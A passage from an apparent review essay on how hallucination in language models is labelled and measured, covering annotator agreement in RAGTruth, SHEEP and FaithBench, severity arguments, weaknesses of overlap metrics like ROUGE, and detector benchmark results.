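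### Types of error and the words at fault

RAGTruth divides errors into conflicts, which contradict the source, and baseless information, which the source does not support. These types match the most common definitions of intrinsic and extrinsic errors. Each type can be evident or subtle. An evident conflict, such as a wrong number, is easy to verify, while a subtle one shifts the meaning, for instance by using a term that implies a different severity.

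The difference between evident and subtle can be hard to see even in the paper's main example. A passage recommends a 3D ultrasound between weeks 20 and 32 of pregnancy for good pictures, and says the best pictures come between weeks 24 and 30. A model recommended weeks 20 to 32 "for the best pictures". This is annotated as an evident conflict, presumably because the numbers differ, but the model only changed "good" to "best".

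Niu and colleagues don't report agreement for each type, so we can't tell how consistently annotators separated evident errors from subtle ones. The annotators marked very little text as subtle conflicts, which made up 339 of the 49,326 hallucinated characters (0.7%) in the answers and summaries that *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026) examined.

Two extra labels mark cases that are hallucinations under some definitions but not others. Annotators counted an addition that might be true, such as the name of a local police officer, as a hallucination, but also tagged it "implicit_true". They used another tag when a model treated a blank field in a record as "no". For example, if the parking field in the Alder Street record were blank, "The clinic has no parking" would get this tag. Researchers who don't consider these cases hallucinations can remove them.

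People agree less about which words are at fault than about whether a response contains an error. In RAGTruth, agreement was 91.8% for responses and 78.8% for spans, the marked stretches of text. Mu-SHROOM, the 2025 edition of SHROOM, asked participants to mark spans in answers in 14 languages. Its organizers found high disagreement among the annotators who did the same task.

The 2026 edition used SHEEP, a dataset of 20,000 answers to questions about images, in Chinese, English, French and Italian. Three annotators marked each answer. In one example from *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, a model was asked what a black sheep was doing and answered in French that it was grazing. All three annotators labelled the error an invention, but they marked different spans. One marked four short stretches totalling 90 characters, another two longer ones totalling 111, and the third all 168 characters,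 although the annotators were told to mark the minimum that would need changing.

Intersection over union is a common measure of the overlap between two people's annotations. It is the number of characters that both people marked divided by the number that at least one marked. The three pairs of annotators scored 0.54, 0.58 and 0.66, an average of 0.59. These scores indicate considerable disagreement, but a reader would probably regard all three annotations as the same finding.

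The SHEEP scheme distinguishes inventions, which aren't in the image, from mischaracterizations, which are in the image but wrongly described. Annotators' labels for these types often differed from those of the people who wrote deliberately false answers for the dataset. The confusion is understandable because the two types overlap in the guidelines. "Red bus" is an invention if no bus is visible, and calling a van a "bus" is a mischaracterization, so both rules apply if the picture shows a red van and no bus.

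Annotators agreed more when people had deliberately put a single, discoverable mistake in each answer than when the answers were randomly chosen model outputs. Agreement on planted errors may therefore overstate how well people would agree on a chatbot's ordinary output.

SHEEP also shows how an instruction can keep annotators from considering how confidently a claim is stated. The paper states that expressions of uncertainty are not hallucinations, but its guidelines told annotators to ignore phrases such as "it might be" and judge the underlying claim. An annotator who followed them would mark "Thailand" in both "This is a beach in Thailand" and "This might be a beach in Thailand".

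None of these datasets had annotators label fluency, plausibility or confidence separately. There is less evidence on those attributes, and some of it is discouraging. For example, PhantomBench's two raters agreed at a near-chance level on how well formed invented technical terms seemed.

### Benign and questionable hallucinations

Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FaithBench*, wanted labels for cases that a strict test of faithfulness treats too simply. They collected summaries by ten language models of the time, choosing passages for which automatic detectors often disagreed about the summaries. Eleven annotators, mostly specialists in hallucination, marked spans with one of three labels:

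- Unwanted: a clear hallucination that contradicts the passage, or that is neither supported by it nor true.
- Benign: a clear hallucination that a reader would accept because world knowledge, common sense or logic supports it.
- Questionable: a case on which people may reasonably differ.

When faithfulness and truth conflict, it is sometimes unclear which label applies. If a passage states that water has a smell and a summary calls water odourless, the summary could be labelled "unwanted" because it contradicts the passage, or "benign" because world knowledge supports it.

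Bao and colleagues measured agreement by giving each summary the worst label that an annotator had used in it. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.748 for summaries labelled either unwanted or free of hallucination. It fell to 0.679 when they grouped benign cases with the summaries free of hallucination, and to 0.58 when they also included "questionable" as a third class. The specialists agreed fairly well on clear errors but much less on borderline ones.

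Even the highest figure probably overstates how reliably people apply the labels. Annotators first worked alone, with alpha sometimes as low as 0, and then discussed their disagreements. Discussion can correct oversights, but it also makes the final labels less independent. On the other hand, the selected texts were difficult, and people would presumably agree more on easier summaries.

The choice of labels changed how the models compared. These are the percentages of summaries that count as hallucinated for four of the ten:

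| Model | Unwanted only | Unwanted or questionable | Any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.3% | 52.5% | 65.6% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.3% | 54.1% | 62.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49.2% | 62.3% | 83.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 52.5% | 59.0% | 65.6% |

Claude had a slightly lower rate of unwanted hallucinations than Gemini, but a much higher rate when benign ones are included, because it often added acceptable information. The rates are high because the texts were chosen to be difficult.

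### What a yes-or-no label hides

In the 2025 blog post *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, Reiter argues that most academic work wrongly treats hallucination as a yes-or-no matter. One problem is that hallucinations differ in severity. If a summary of a medical consultation wrongly reports that the patient was vomiting, the patient may get the wrong care, but the same error about the patient's wife would probably have no effect. A system with more hallucinations could therefore be preferable if fewer of them did damage.

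Some statements are true but misleading. Reiter quotes a basketball report in which Marc Gasol scored 18 points, "leading the Grizzlies", and Isaiah Thomas "added" 15. Thomas did score 15, but for the other team. Reiter would count any statement as a hallucination if it leads the reader to believe something false.

Other cases are doubtful because the wording can be interpreted in different ways. Readers disagreed about whether a team's "frontcourt" had done most of the damage because some took the word to mean two players and others three. People may also disagree about whether a tourist attraction 10 km away is "close".

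The argument about severity is convincing, but some benchmarks record severity without using it. For example, *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) treats a response in the question-answering part of RAGTruth as hallucinated if it contains a marked span of any type. The paper acknowledges that this discards type and severity. A detector therefore gets the same credit for finding a dangerous contradiction as for finding a harmless embellishment.

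Reiter's rule for misleading statements is harder to apply because annotators would have to predict what a reader will infer. With this rule, they would flag the sentence about Thomas, which would pass if they checked each claim separately. But the label would depend on the reader, as it does under definitions that require plausibility, and people would probably agree on it less often than on whether a source supports a claim.

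SHROOM keeps the annotators' individual votes on doubtful cases. Its organizers scored systems on whether they matched the majority and on whether their probabilities rose with the share of annotators who saw a hallucination. The votes record disagreement but not the severity of an error. Three votes out of five could mean that the error is minor, that the wording is ambiguous or that two people were careless. *CCNU at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025), by a team that entered Mu-SHROOM, therefore proposes looking for an annotation scheme that handles both disagreement and severity.

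### What overlap scores measure

Many papers avoid these difficulties by using an automatic score. In their audit, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues sorted the 87 papers that measured hallucination by method:

| Method | Share |
|---|---|
| Statistical metrics, such as word overlap | 35.2% |
| Data-driven metrics, which use curated datasets or trained models | 26.1% |
| Human evaluation | 10.2% |
| Human evaluation combined with statistical metrics | 28.4% |

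The percentages correspond exactly to 31, 23, 9 and 25 papers, a total of 88, so one paper may have been counted twice. About three in five papers used no human judgments. Even papers in the same category had little in common, and the statistical group alone used 25 different metrics.

Word-overlap scores such as ROUGE count the words or phrases that an output shares with a model text, usually one that a person wrote. Suppose the model text is "The Alder Street clinic opened in 2015 and has four doctors", and two systems write these sentences:

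- "The Alder Street clinic opened in 2012 and has four doctors."
- "Four physicians work at the Alder Street practice, founded in 2015."

All three sentences have 11 words. The first output shares 10 of them with the model text and scores 10/11, or 0.91, although it gives the wrong year. The second is faithful but shares only six words, so it scores 0.55. The score measures similar wording, so a single wrong word can reverse a claim's meaning while barely changing the score.

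Mickus and colleagues write that current metrics describe fluency better than correctness. That is true of perplexity, but a score that counts single words doesn't measure fluency, because it would give the 11 words of the model text a perfect 1 even in reverse order. Scores that count longer phrases are lower for scrambled text, but they are also lower for a fluent paraphrase.

Overlap with a reference text is closest to one sense of plausibility, resemblance to a typical correct answer. It can expose a translation unrelated to the original, but it is a poor guide to smaller errors because a low score may equally mean that the output omits something or uses different words. If the reference text is a journalist's summary with facts from outside the article, a system can even score higher by inventing the same facts.

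Narayanan Venkit and colleagues criticize ROUGE and CHAIR because exact matching requires complicated hand-written rules. That objection fits CHAIR, which looks for objects in a caption that aren't in the image and so has to recognize different names for the same object. ROUGE has a more basic problem, which is that it doesn't check whether a claim is true or supported.

### Detectors tested against human labels

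Trained detectors and language models used as judges are meant to check support directly, often by testing entailment. In the first SHROOM competition's track without access to the model that wrote the outputs, the best system matched the annotators' majority label on 84.7% of outputs, compared with 59.3% for always answering "not a hallucination". In the track with access, the figures were 81.3% and 63.3%.

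Mickus and colleagues point out that a system could score about 85% by getting every clear case right and guessing on the 30% of cases where annotators were split (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85). This calculation explains why results might level off near that score, but it doesn't establish that the systems' errors fell on the split cases.

Detectors did far worse on FaithBench. Bao and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of hallucinated summaries that a detector flags and the share of acceptable summaries that it passes. The twelve detectors scored between 45% and 58%, and guessing would score 50%. Low scores were likely because Bao and colleagues had chosen summaries on which such detectors disagreed.

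*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) re-tested language models on the same human labels, using a method called FaithJudge, and got better results. Balanced accuracy ranged from 60.8% for Llama 3.1 8B to 84.0% for OpenAI's o3-mini. GPT-4o rose from 56.3% in the earlier test to 79.5%, so newer models can't explain the whole improvement. A majority vote among three or four models did no better than o3-mini alone.

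An overall score can also hide large differences between types of error. The detector in *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* compares the words of a response with the source. On RAGTruth, it found 75.8% of evident baseless information and 82.9% of subtle baseless information, but only 15.8% of evident conflicts and 18.3% of subtle conflicts. The paper suggests that baseless information stands out because nothing like it appears in the source. A contradiction may reuse most of the source's words, as the Alder Street sentence with the wrong year does. This detector's success depended much more on whether an error was intrinsic or extrinsic than on whether people considered it evident.

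Systems achieved modest results in the latest SHROOM competition, where they had to mark errors in answers about images. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports on 27 teams. The best average character-by-character correlation between a system's probabilities and the annotators' marks was 0.58, or 0.46 when systems also had to name the type of error. The best intersection over union was 0.51. The annotators often disagreed about which spans to mark, so a perfect score isn't a realistic target.

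The rankings were also unstable. When the organizers repeatedly resampled the test questions, the leading English system's rank varied from 1st to 10th. Another problem is that a system gets full credit for leaving an answer unmarked if it has no marked error, as was the case for 15.5% to 25.5% of answers, depending on the language. A program that never marked anything would therefore score roughly 0.16 to 0.26 on overlap. The competing systems left 30.7% to 46.0% of answers unmarked, and Vázquez and colleagues recommend separately scoring the decision to mark an answer or leave it unmarked.

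A language model used as a judge may favour its own answers. In the SHEEP study, Gemma 3 was less likely to find hallucinations in its own answers than in those of other models. It chose labels with 66% accuracy on errors written by people but only 46% to 57% on answers by the five models, even though the researchers accepted any label that at least one annotator had chosen.

### Perceived reliability

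*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* measures perceived reliability, not actual error. It has ten items, one positive and one negative for each of five qualities: factual accuracy, source reliability, logical coherence, deceptiveness of presentation and responsiveness to correction. People rate each item on a five-point scale and take about four minutes to complete the questionnaire.

The 193 participants in the validation study, who had no professional experience of AI, made 386 evaluations. Their average scores were 0.09 for non-deceptive presentation, 0.18 for being able to verify sources, and 0.34 for factual accuracy. The paper concludes that people saw sourcing and presentation, more than correctness, as the main weakness.

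The higher score for accuracy may partly reflect errors that people missed, since a missing source is easier to notice than a convincing error.

The scale's alpha of 0.87 is also easy to misread, because it is Cronbach's alpha, not Krippendorff's. Cronbach's alpha measures how closely the items in a questionnaire vary together. If the average correlation between k items is r, then

α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r),

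when all the items have equal variance. For ten items, an alpha of 0.87 corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.4. People who gave a favourable answer to one item therefore tended to give favourable answers to the others. But the participants wrote their own prompts and so judged different texts, which means that the study can't show whether two readers of the same answer would find it equally reliable.
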